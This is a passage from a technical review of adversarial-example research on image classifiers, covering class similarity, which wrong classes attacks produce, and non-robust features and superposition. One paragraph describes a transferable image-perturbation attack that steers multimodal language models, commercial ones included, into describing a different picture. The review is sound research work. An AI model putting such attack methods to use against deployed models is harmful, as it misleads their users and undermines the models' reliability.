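| ResNet-50 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.30–0.65 | 0.36–0.77 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.23–0.29 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.52–0.63 |
| MobileNet | 0.14–0.19 | 0.44–0.60 | 0.62–0.84 |

On all three networks, the range for the most likely wrong class lies entirely below the range for a random class. The difference is therefore probably real, rather than a result of the attack searching less well for distant targets. This is not certain, because random points can miss the steepest spots. On Inception-v3, the estimated minimum exceeded the change that CW found for 15% to 25% of the pictures, depending on the target. On the other two networks, this happened for at most 4%.

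A network's probabilities identify the few wrong classes that are easy to reach, but they barely indicate which of the hundreds of others are hardest. On ResNet-50, CW needed a change three times as large for a random class as for the most likely wrong class, but only 19% larger for the least likely class than for a random one. The latter difference was 6% on Inception-v3 and 39% on MobileNet. These results fit the warning by Hinton and colleagues that very negative logits may be mostly noise.

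### Pairs of digits

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, measured the distance between each pair of classes. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and used the CW attack to find the smallest $L_2$ change that turns each digit into each of the others. Because this takes a long time, they used one typical image per digit, which they chose by attacking 100 images of that digit and keeping the one whose distances were closest to the average.

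The mean distance over all pairs was 2.28, with 1.21 for the closest pair and 3.84 for the furthest. Across 100 training runs of the same network, the closest and furthest distances varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so the gap was not due to chance in one run. The gap also remained when the network's design and training method were changed. In every variant with both distances reported, the furthest pair was at least 2.5 times as far apart as the closest.

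Burkard and Lagesse expected these distances to follow appearance, because a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 4. However, they had no separate measure of appearance to compare the distances with. In their analysis, they call two digits similar if a small change turns one into the other. That definition makes similar classes easy to reach regardless of what the network has learned.

### Scratches and search effort

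*Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (Jere, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) compares the difficulty of each pair of CIFAR-10 classes with an outside measure of similarity, WordNet's. The attack draws a few thin lines or curves across a picture and searches for colours that make the classifier give the target class. It has no access to the network's internals, so it tries 40 sets of colours at a time, uses the resulting probabilities to pick the best sets, and generates the next 40 from those.

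The outcome is the number of queries (classifications) the attack needed. This measures effort, which may not correspond to the size of the change. The attack could even use colour values outside the range of a valid image.

Jere and colleagues suspect that similarity makes an attack easier but that WordNet is too simple to capture it. Their averages for individual pairs support both halves of this. Grouping the pairs into animals and vehicles gives these mean numbers of queries:

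| Original picture | Target is an animal | Target is a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1,770 | 2,950 |
| Vehicle | 3,970 | 2,440 |

Moving an image's label between animals and vehicles took over 60% more queries than moving it within either group. For example, getting a cat classified as another animal took between 1,099 queries (bird) and 2,187 (horse), while every vehicle took more than any animal, including truck at 2,642.

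WordNet's finer distinctions add little to the simple division between animals and vehicles. Over all 90 combinations of original and target class, the correlation between WordNet similarity and the number of queries is about −0.48, which accounts for 23% of the variation. Whether the two classes are of the same kind (both animals or both vehicles) accounts for 29%.

One reason is that classes with little in common in WordNet can look alike in photographs. Getting a bird classified as a frog, its closest class in WordNet, took 1,764 queries. The easiest target for a bird was airplane, which took 889, and both birds and airplanes often appear in photographs as small shapes against the sky.

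Another reason is that difficulty depends on direction. Turning a ship into an airplane took 704 queries, while turning an airplane into a ship took 3,157. WordNet similarity and all other measures of distance between two classes are the same in both directions, so they can't explain this gap. Some classes are hard to reach or leave. Ships were the hardest target on average, automobiles were the hardest to turn into something else, and deer were the easiest.

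These numbers are rough. Jere and colleagues attacked 500 pictures for this comparison, which leaves only five or six for each pair. The way they scored the colours may also have favoured similar classes. With $p_t$ for the probability of the target and $p_y$ for that of the original class, the search maximised

$$\log p_t - 50 \log p_y$$

Lowering the original class therefore counted 50 times as much as raising the target, which makes the search behave much like an untargeted attack. If this tends to move a cat picture towards other animals, a search for "dog" will finish sooner than a search for "truck", even if both require equally large changes.

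### A small correlation in multimodal models

The most recent evidence comes from models that describe pictures in words instead of choosing from a list of classes. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked twelve such models, six of them commercial, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The attack changes one picture, within an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, until several openly available image encoders give it features close to those of a second picture. The aim is to make the attacked model describe the second picture. Jia and colleagues had each model describe both the altered picture and the second one, then asked GPT-4o to rate how similar the descriptions were. They counted a rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a success.

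Jia and colleagues afterwards compared the successful attacks with the failures. On all twelve models, the original and target pictures were slightly more alike, as measured by CLIP, when the attack succeeded. The average similarity was 0.474 for successes and 0.466 for failures on the open models, and 0.475 and 0.466 on the commercial ones. They call this an association and say it does not establish a cause.

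All twelve models agree, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because each model received the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. A few odd pairs among the failures could have affected all twelve results. The scoring also favors similar pairs. If the original picture shows a dog on a lawn and the target shows a cat on a lawn, a model that ignores the attack completely may still produce a description close enough to the target to count as a success. Even without these problems, a difference of less than 0.01 would suggest that similarity matters very little for this attack. However, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on the open models and 75% on the commercial ones, so the budget may again have been large enough to hide most of the effect.

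### Meaning, appearance or the network's own scores

The network's own scores have the most direct support as a predictor of how large a change an attack needs. On the three ImageNet networks, reaching a random class took two to three times as large a change as reaching the most likely wrong class. The scores' advantage over WordNet is that they can differ between two pictures of the same class. A cat photographed in a car may be closer to "truck" than a cat on a sofa. The scores are still incomplete, since Melamed and colleagues found better targets by also considering how quickly the logit gap closes.

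Filus and Cruz-Duarte's experiments suggest that language-based measures work to the extent that they agree with the network about which classes are similar. Over all networks and attacks, the most similar targets according to WordNet and CLIP had the highest success rates, 56% and 55%, compared with 48% for BERT and 46% for TinyLLAMA. When Filus and Cruz-Duarte compared classes using only the networks' last-layer weights, and no pictures, the targets chosen using WordNet and CLIP were also the closest, and those chosen using TinyLLAMA were the furthest.

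For the least similar targets, average success rates across the five attacks ranged from 39% for CLIP to 44% for WordNet. These averages are hard to interpret because MIM and PGD nearly always succeeded, and two attacks that always succeed would give an average of 40% even if the other three always failed. WordNet's slightly higher figure probably reflects its many ties among distant classes, since the tied class that happens to come first may not be especially hard to reach.

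WordNet did just as well as CLIP even though it contains no images, so CLIP's lead over BERT and TinyLLAMA, which also didn't learn from images, is weak evidence that appearance matters more than meaning. WordNet probably matched CLIP because the nearest relative of an ImageNet class is often something like another breed of dog, which is close in both meaning and appearance. Telling the two effects apart requires pairs of classes that are close in one but not the other. The clearest example in these experiments is the bird that was easier to turn into an airplane than into any other animal.

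## Which wrong classes attacks produce when any error will do

An image usually needs a larger change to be misclassified as a dissimilar class than as a similar one. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so it should produce a similar one more often than chance predicts. This happens on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the fourth step of the explanation is wrong for ordinary attacks. But similar classes don't always make up most of the errors. On CIFAR-100, most attacked images are misclassified outside their superclass, and a few unusual attacks make the classifier assign images of almost anything to the same class.

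### Dogs that become other dogs

The largest count comes from Ozbulak and colleagues. They began with 19,025 ImageNet images that seven networks, including two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They ran PGD and CW on one network at a time, aiming each attack at a chosen wrong class, and showed the altered images to the other networks. They counted an image if another network gave it a class that was neither correct nor the attack's target, which yielded 289,244 adversarial examples.

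Of these, 71.1% landed in one of the five classes that the second network had ranked highest for the original image. One of the five is the correct class, which isn't an error, so just four wrong classes account for the 71.1%. If all 999 wrong classes were equally likely, four of them would receive 0.4%. Many examples also stayed within their WordNet group:

| Original image | Classes in group | Stayed in group, by chance | Stayed in group, observed | Landed in top five |
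|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 4.2% | 58.6% | 80.0% |
| Feline | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 2.5% | 38.6% | 74.1% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 0.3% | 15.4% | 62.2% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 63.8% |

The chance figures assume that all 999 wrong classes are equally likely. Fewer of the felines stayed in their group, but they are the stronger evidence because 51.3% is over forty times the chance figure.

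The last column varies much less than the one before it. The network's own ranking of the original image predicts the error fairly well for every group, whereas WordNet predicts it well for dogs and hardly at all for mechanisms. Mechanisms presumably share a function rather than an appearance, so a network that learns from pictures is unlikely to confuse them with one another.

Each of these attacks targeted a class on one network but produced a different wrong class on another, so they were not untargeted attacks in the usual sense. A change tuned to the first network probably acts partly as noise on the second, weakening the evidence for the correct class so that the network outputs the next most likely class. Attacking the second network directly could produce different errors. The sample also includes only attacks that transferred, and it overrepresents canines, which make up 13% of the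 original images but 18% of the adversarial examples.

The PGD budget was 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255, because Ozbulak and colleagues wanted many examples to transfer. A budget that large should also allow errors into dissimilar classes, so it probably doesn't explain why the errors tended to fall in similar ones. CW, which has no fixed budget, gave similar results. With CW, 83% of the canine examples and 48% of the feline ones stayed in their group, compared with 86% and 54% with PGD.

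### Leaving the superclass

Kumano and colleagues attacked the networks directly. They ran up to 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 on a standard and a robust network for CIFAR-100, and on another such pair for ImageNet. They then measured how many images the network still placed in the right superclass. For CIFAR-100 they used the 20 official superclasses, and for ImageNet 558 much smaller groups with an average of 1.8 classes. They compared ordinary untargeted attacks with superclass attacks, which deliberately look for a class outside the group:

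| Images in the right superclass | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Untargeted attack | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Superclass attack | 0% | 26.1% | 0% | 21.5% |

On the standard network, 26.5% of the CIFAR-100 images ended in their own superclass after the untargeted attack, compared with about 4% if the attack had picked wrong classes at random. The preference for similar classes is probably stronger than this comparison suggests, because the attack didn't stop at the first error. If it turned a maple into an oak, it continued, and it stopped early only if the predicted class was no longer a tree. An attack that chose a new class at random at every step would almost certainly have left the superclass long before step 100.

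The 26.5% is also the lowest of four results Kumano and colleagues got with different untargeted losses. Ordinary cross-entropy left 30.1% of images in the right superclass, and the CW loss left 34.7%. These figures include any images the network still classified correctly, though there should be few of those on a standard network with this budget.

On ImageNet, a typical image's class shares its group with only about two other classes, so a wrong class picked at random would fall in the same group 0.2% of the time. When the standard network was attacked, 12.2% of the wrong classes did.

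Still, about 70% of the CIFAR-100 images that started in the right superclass ended up in a different one. This figure includes some confusions between similar classes, because the official superclasses separate wolves (large carnivores) from foxes (medium-sized mammals), and buses from streetcars.

Many of the images that stayed in their superclass could have been moved out of it within the same budget. On the standard network, a targeted attack on the highest-ranked class outside the superclass succeeded every time, so this was true of all the 26.5% that stayed under the untargeted attack. On the robust network, the superclass attack lowered the share still in the superclass from 43.1% to 26.1%, so at least another 17% of the images could have been moved out. The remaining 26.1% withstood the superclass attack, and the network may still have classified many of them correctly.

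*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of a superclass attack, which ran a targeted PGD attack toward each class outside the image's superclass in turn until one worked. Kumano and colleagues sped this up by starting with the outside classes that have the highest logits. On the robust CIFAR-100 network, trying all 95 outside classes took 138 minutes and left 25.4% of the images in the right superclass. Trying only the top three took 4 minutes and left 26.1%, so the logits identify most of the less similar classes that an attack can reach.

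A single attack on the whole superclass is faster still, but it needs a suitable loss. An obvious choice is to add up the cross-entropy losses of all the classes in the superclass $S$:

$$-\sum_{i \in S} \log p_i$$

This works badly because raising this loss can make the correct class more likely. The attack changes the correct class's logit with a weight of $|S|\,p_y - 1$. With five classes in the superclass and a probability of 0.9 for the correct one, the weight is $5 \times 0.9 - 1 = +3.5$, so the attack raises that logit. The loss still rises because the other four classes become less likely. Kumano and colleagues found that 77.2% of the images stayed in the right superclass after 100 steps. Their best single attack instead weights each logit by the probability of its class. It moved every image out of its superclass on the standard network, but 26.3% stayed in their superclass on the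 robust network.

### Cats, dogs and trucks in robust models

On small images, untargeted attacks clearly tend to produce similar classes, even in standard models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* reports that untargeted PGD turned over 40% of CIFAR-10 dog images into cats, while a uniform choice would give 11%. The paper attributes this to the attack gradient, which gives more weight to classes with higher probabilities and so in effect aims the attack at similar classes.

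Robust models provide a stricter test because attacks within the usual budget can't produce many of the wrong classes. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, counted the errors of robust models on six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the models often classified attacked cats as dogs and attacked dogs as cats. On STL-10, a similar dataset, they almost never classified an attacked dog as a truck. The errors were also roughly symmetric, meaning that if the models often mistook class A for class B, they also often mistook B for A.

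Tian and colleagues tested how much attacks depend on the most similar class by removing it from training. Attacks had made one robust CIFAR-10 model classify 200 cat images as dogs. They removed all dogs from the training set, retrained the model and repeated the attack. The new model classified 119 of the 200 attacked images correctly, so for these images the attack found no other wrong class within the budget. Part of this effect may come from the retraining itself, since a model that needn't distinguish cats from dogs has an easier task.

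The pattern appears with more than one way of training. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the errors of robust CIFAR-10 models from many research groups and found that a few pairs of classes accounted for most of them. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found that PGD attacks on a robust ResNet-18 mostly caused confusion among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs.

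Schwinn and colleagues suspected that untargeted attacks miss some errors because they try so few classes. They designed an attack that adds random noise to the model's outputs, which encourages it to explore other directions, and that also rescales the logits. It beat the best of three standard losses on all 19 models they tested, but the median improvement was only about half a percentage point. Overlooked classes therefore seem to matter little for most robust models. (One model lost almost 14 points, but its logits were so close together that ordinary attacks worked poorly on it.)

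### Shared backgrounds

Some of the common pairs have little to do with meaning. Besides cat with dog and car with truck, Schwinn and colleagues list airplane with ship, deer with frog, and deer with bird. They point out that the images in these pairs often have similar backgrounds. Airplanes, ships and trucks are all vehicles, but only airplanes and ships regularly appear against a large expanse of blue.

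Tian and colleagues tested the role of backgrounds by adding them to MNIST, whose digits normally all have the same plain background. Some pairs of digits, such as 2 and 3, shared a background, while others, such as 2 and 5, had different ones. After the researchers trained a robust model on these images, attacks made it mistake digits for others with the same background. Because they chose the backgrounds, this is better evidence that backgrounds affect the errors than the pairs in CIFAR-10, where animals that look alike also tend to live in similar places.

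They also replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of cats with plain white. A robust model's accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%, but its accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. The number of cats it classified as dogs under attack fell from 254 to 136, while the number it classified as airplanes rose from 34 to 76, perhaps because airplanes often appear against a pale sky. Only the backgrounds had changed, so which wrong classes were close depended partly on the background.

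### Attacks compared with ordinary mistakes

Classifiers also confuse similar classes on unaltered images. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that cats and dogs had the lowest accuracy of all CIFAR-10 classes on such images, and attributed this to the features the two classes share. An attack might therefore just produce more of the mistakes a model already makes.

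Ma and colleagues checked this by taking all the images that a model got wrong and calculating the share it still placed in the right superclass. They did this for unaltered images and for images under an untargeted PGD attack with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. For CIFAR-10, the superclasses were animals and vehicles:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
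|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

If the wrong class were chosen uniformly at random and every class had the same number of errors, the shares would be 47% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100. All the figures are well above these baselines, and the attack changes them by at most about 8 percentage points. It makes errors slightly less similar to the correct class on CIFAR-10 and slightly more similar on CIFAR-100.

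The CIFAR-100 figures also show that errors can strongly favor similar classes even when most of them fall on dissimilar ones. On the standard model, 36.8% of the errors under attack fell on the four other classes in the correct superclass, and 63.2% fell on the 95 classes outside it. The average class in the correct superclass therefore received about 14 times as many errors as the average class outside it.

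This comparison isn't quite like for like, because a standard model makes mistakes on only a small share of unaltered images, and these may be unusual ones, such as a dog that looks like a cat even to a person. Under attack, it also fails on ordinary pictures. Tian and colleagues give more detailed figures for a single class. A robust model classified the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 cats before and after an attack, with these errors:

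| Wrong class | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 88 (30%) | 254 (34%) |
| Frog | 64 (22%) | 139 (19%) |
| Bird | 43 (15%) | 82 (11%) |
| Deer | 38 (13%) | 113 (15%) |
| Airplane | 18 (6%) | 34 (5%) |
| Horse | 15 (5%) | 53 (7%) |
| Truck | 14 (5%) | 33 (4%) |
| Ship | 6 (2%) | 14 (2%) |
| Automobile | 4 (1%) | 16 (2%) |
| All errors | 290 | 738 |

The attack produced two and a half times as many errors but distributed them across classes in almost the same way. Moving 9% of them to other classes would make the two distributions identical. Animals account for 86% of the errors before the attack and 87% after it, compared with 56% by chance.

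Some of this agreement is automatic, because the second column also includes the images the model got wrong before the attack. If those images all kept their original wrong class, the attack added 448 new errors, of which 37% were classified as dogs, 4% as trucks and 88% as animals of some kind, so the pattern holds for the new errors too. However, the attack was a version of PGD that multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax, which gives more weight to the classes the model already ranks highest. Plain PGD might follow the model's ordinary mistakes a little less closely.

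Backgrounds are an exception. In the MNIST experiment, they influenced errors under attack much more than errors on unaltered images. Similarly, the white background barely affected how well the model recognised unaltered cats. Attacks can therefore reveal similarities that barely show in a model's ordinary mistakes.

A better control would take each correctly classified image, note which wrong class the model ranks highest, and check whether an attack on the same model produces that class. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this for untargeted PGD, but Mopuri and colleagues ran a similar test of several attacks on older ImageNet networks, using 10,000 images that the networks classified correctly. DeepFool nearly always swapped the network's first and second choices, and the correct class never fell below third place. The version of CW they used behaved similarly. Both attacks look for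 the smallest change that causes an error, so they push the image into the nearest wrong class.

PGD pushed the correct class much lower in the ranking than DeepFool and CW did, and its errors were less similar in meaning to the original class. This makes sense because PGD can continue past the nearest boundary. Counting its errors therefore doesn't always show which class was nearest.

In a few of the errors DeepFool caused, the network confused classes that look alike but are far apart in WordNet, such as brain coral and jackfruit. But Mopuri and colleagues found that the classes a network ranked highest were generally similar in both appearance and meaning.

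### When the attack determines the class

Some attacks come much closer to what the fourth step of the explanation describes. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every image. Mopuri and colleagues found that, under one such perturbation, GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, assigned 50,000 ImageNet images to only 17% of the available classes. The wrong classes were also less similar to the original ones than those produced by most attacks that adapt to each image. Similarity still had some influence, since universal perturbations also caused dogs to be misclassified as other breeds.

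*Almost for Free* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Its attack passes every image through the same small filter, which recalculates each pixel from the 5×5 block of pixels around it. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, 39.1% of the successful attacks ended in "window screen", compared with 0.1% if all classes were equally likely. The next most common classes included "spider web" and "harp", which suggests that the filter leaves a pattern of fine lines. When the filter was allowed to change images more, "window screen" fell out of the top five, and "swing" and "mountain bike" became the most common classes, at 20.1% and 10.4%.

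Such an attack can make a network label pictures of both a cat and a truck as a window screen. The filter probably adds features that the network associates with window screens, and these can outweigh the original picture's features. The shared label doesn't show that the network fails to represent similarity between classes, or that window screen is the class nearest to either picture.

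## Other explanations for small perturbations that cross between unlike classes

A tiny change to an image is enough to make a standard model assign it even to an unlike class. Classifiers with only two classes have the same weakness, so a lack of information about class similarity isn't needed to explain it. Two other explanations, non-robust features and superposition, account for small perturbations without relying on similarity. On real images, the evidence for non-robust features is stronger.

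### Classifiers with two classes

With two classes, each image has only one wrong class, so one-hot labels don't omit any comparison between wrong classes. Softening the labels doesn't add one either, because labels of (0.9, 0.1) for cats and (0.1, 0.9) for trucks are the same as uniform label smoothing.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The networks classified 94% of test images correctly on average. The attack computed the gradient once, tried 256 step lengths in that direction and kept the shortest that changed the answer. It fooled the networks on 79% of the test images they had classified correctly. These are some of the results, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

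| Pair | Test images fooled | Average $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 99.8% | 0.35 |
| Cat and truck | 78.1% | 0.72 |
| Automobile and truck | 88.0% | 0.74 |
| Cat and ship | 92.0% | 1.29 |
| Frog and ship | 69.8% | 1.42 |

A change of 0.72, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 3 brightness steps out of 255. A network trained only to tell cats from trucks therefore still confuses them after a very small change. This means missing similarity isn't necessary for small perturbations to cross between unlike classes, though it could still make a classifier with many classes even weaker.

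Nor does it make similarity irrelevant. The average change is 0.61 for two animals, 1.04 for two vehicles and 1.16 for an animal and a vehicle. The labels can't have caused these differences, so they presumably come from the images. (The sizes are rough. A better attack might find smaller changes, and the averages leave out images on which the attack failed.)

Two-class problems also show how a classifier can be accurate and fragile at once. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) starts with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and tilts its weight vector $w$ towards a direction $u$ in which natural images hardly vary:

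$$w' = w + k u$$

Suppose that $w$ and $u$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and that images have no component along $u$. Then $w' \cdot x = w \cdot x$, so every answer stays the same, and so does the test accuracy. But the distance from an image to the boundary shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which is about 10 for $k = 10$.

The fragile direction in that example is useless for classification, but a fragile direction can also be useful. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes two classes of line drawings that differ in the orientation of the line and, very slightly, in brightness. A linear classifier can be perfectly accurate using brightness alone, but a slight change in brightness then flips its prediction. A more flexible classifier that used orientation would be just as accurate and much harder to fool.

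### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs are full of such faint but useful patterns. Their definitions use two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

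$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both reduce the loss.

A made-up example shows how strongly this can affect the size of the perturbation needed. Suppose one feature averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is faint but very reliable. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, giving the score $250 f_1 + 4 f_2$. The boundary between the classes is at a score of zero. An average cat scores 29, so it reaches the boundary with a change of $29/\sqrt{250^2 + 4^2} = 0.116$. A classifier that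 used only the second feature would be right about 98% of the time, and an average cat would need a change of 1 to reach its boundary.

If the truck is replaced with a dog, which differs from the cat by only ±0.2 in the second feature, the perturbation needed to fool the most accurate classifier shrinks only from 0.116 to 0.101. For the classifier that ignores the faint feature, it shrinks from 1 to 0.2. So if faint features dominate, reaching an unlike class takes a perturbation only slightly larger than reaching a similar one, and the difference grows once training removes those features. Bai and colleagues did find sharper class blocks when they attacked robust models, although their perturbation budget may also have contributed. The perturbation sizes Carlini and Wagner measured on standard models varied much more between targets than 0.101 and 0.116 do, so real networks can't depend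 on faint features to this extent.

To test whether attacks exploit useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on attacked images with the attack's labels:

1. Take a training image, say of a cat, and choose a target class, say truck.
2. Change the image slightly until a standard model classifies it as a truck.
3. Label the result "truck", although people still see a cat.
4. Do this for the whole training set and train a new network on it in the ordinary way.
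5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each image got a random target. In the other, the target depended on the original class, so that all cats, for instance, got the same wrong label. These are the accuracies on unaltered test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
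| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is the lower of the two but more striking, because a network that had learned from what people see in the images would have given every test cat the wrong label assigned to cats. The new network could do well only by learning the faint patterns that the attack had added, and those patterns also appear in real photographs of the target class.

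An attack that changes a network's label from "cat" to "truck" therefore seems to add real evidence for "truck", though of a kind people don't notice. Such an attack can succeed even if the network has learned how cats and trucks differ. However, the test accuracy combines all pairs of classes, so it doesn't show whether changes from cat to truck carry as much usable evidence as changes from cat to dog.

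A companion experiment is more directly relevant to labels. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and changed it to match the original in a robust model's representation. They kept the original labels and trained a new network on the rebuilt images without any attacks. It was accurate and considerably more robust than a standard model. When they rebuilt the images with a standard model instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So changing the images was enough to make a classifier more robust, even though the labels still had no information about which classes are similar.

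In the random-target version of the experiments, the attack can add a little visible evidence for the target to the images, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from this. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that attacks can work for other reasons, and cite attacks by Preetum Nakkiran that add nothing a new network can learn from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, since the datasets used to demonstrate them are built with supervised models.

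### The directions that identify a class

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) made a similar argument from geometry in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, a year before Ilyas and colleagues. They looked for directions in pixel space along which the boundary around each class curves most. In a CIFAR-10 network, one such direction was a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding enough of this pattern to almost any image, including one of a deer, made the network classify it as a frog.

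These directions also carried most of the information the networks used on ordinary images. Jetley and colleagues kept only the part of each image that lay along the most curved directions, and the network could often classify the image from relatively few of them. Three existing attacks made most of their changes in the same directions. DeepFool needed much larger changes when it had to avoid these directions.

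If the same directions serve both purposes, removing them should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet images to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before they reached AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, and attacks designed for the original network worked on only 41.7% of images. But making the perturbations ten times larger raised that to 88.3%, and they were still less than 2% of the length of an average image.

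They conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. This holds for a network that already relies on them, but not necessarily for every classifier. In the line-drawing example, a classifier can switch from brightness to orientation without losing accuracy.

The frog pattern works on a wide range of images, but this doesn't show that a network treats all classes as simply different, because the amount needed can still depend on class similarity. Jetley and colleagues describe the frog logit as roughly a sum of two parts, one that depends on the amount of the pattern and one that depends on the rest of the image. The same amount of the pattern should then raise the frog logit about equally for a deer and for a truck. If the frog logit starts further below the logit of the image's own class for the truck than for the deer, the truck needs more of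 the pattern.

### Superposition

A network may need to represent more features than its layers have dimensions. It can do so by giving the features directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

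The sum, which is interference from other features, is usually small, but an attacker can give all its terms the same sign. Suppose that 400 features each overlap with "truck" by 0.1. Raising each by 0.005 adds 0.2 to the truck reading, and the total change has a length of only 0.1. A change of the same length to the truck feature alone would add only 0.1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy models trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the models packed in more features and became more vulnerable. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training reduced both.

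Gorton and Lewis then compared ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output using a small number of learned directions. The approximations were more accurate for more robust models, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last block from 126 to 351, although a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

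Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they had no way to change it directly in a real network. Their ResNet results show that robustness is correlated with a proxy for superposition, but not how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

### Interference between classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) studies classification, so it is more relevant to class pairs. In its toy task, each class has its own inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network must pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. As in any linear classifier, the best $L_2$ attack from class $s$ to class $t$ follows the difference between the gradients of the two logits. Here that difference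 is $W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$, where $W_e$ is the first layer's weight matrix. PGD found perturbations close to this direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match alone is little evidence about superposition, because the rule holds whether or not the classes overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) makes the same point.

A better test varied the crowding by changing the number of classes. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Crowding may not explain the whole drop, because adding classes also adds wrong answers that an attack can produce. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct one.

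The two-class toy network resists attacks, but the real two-class networks of Sutton and colleagues do not. Overlap between class vectors can't explain the difference, because the real networks have a single output, but overlap between features in earlier layers could.

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the logits. They measured the overlap between classes as the average absolute cosine between weight vectors. They also checked whether this overlap predicted an attack's side effects. In one attack that turned a truck into an automobile, for example, the change also raised the score for ship and lowered the one for horse. The prediction for each other class $c$ is $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, and the last column shows how well it correlated with the actual push. The attack is PGD with a budget of 2/255:

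| Dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

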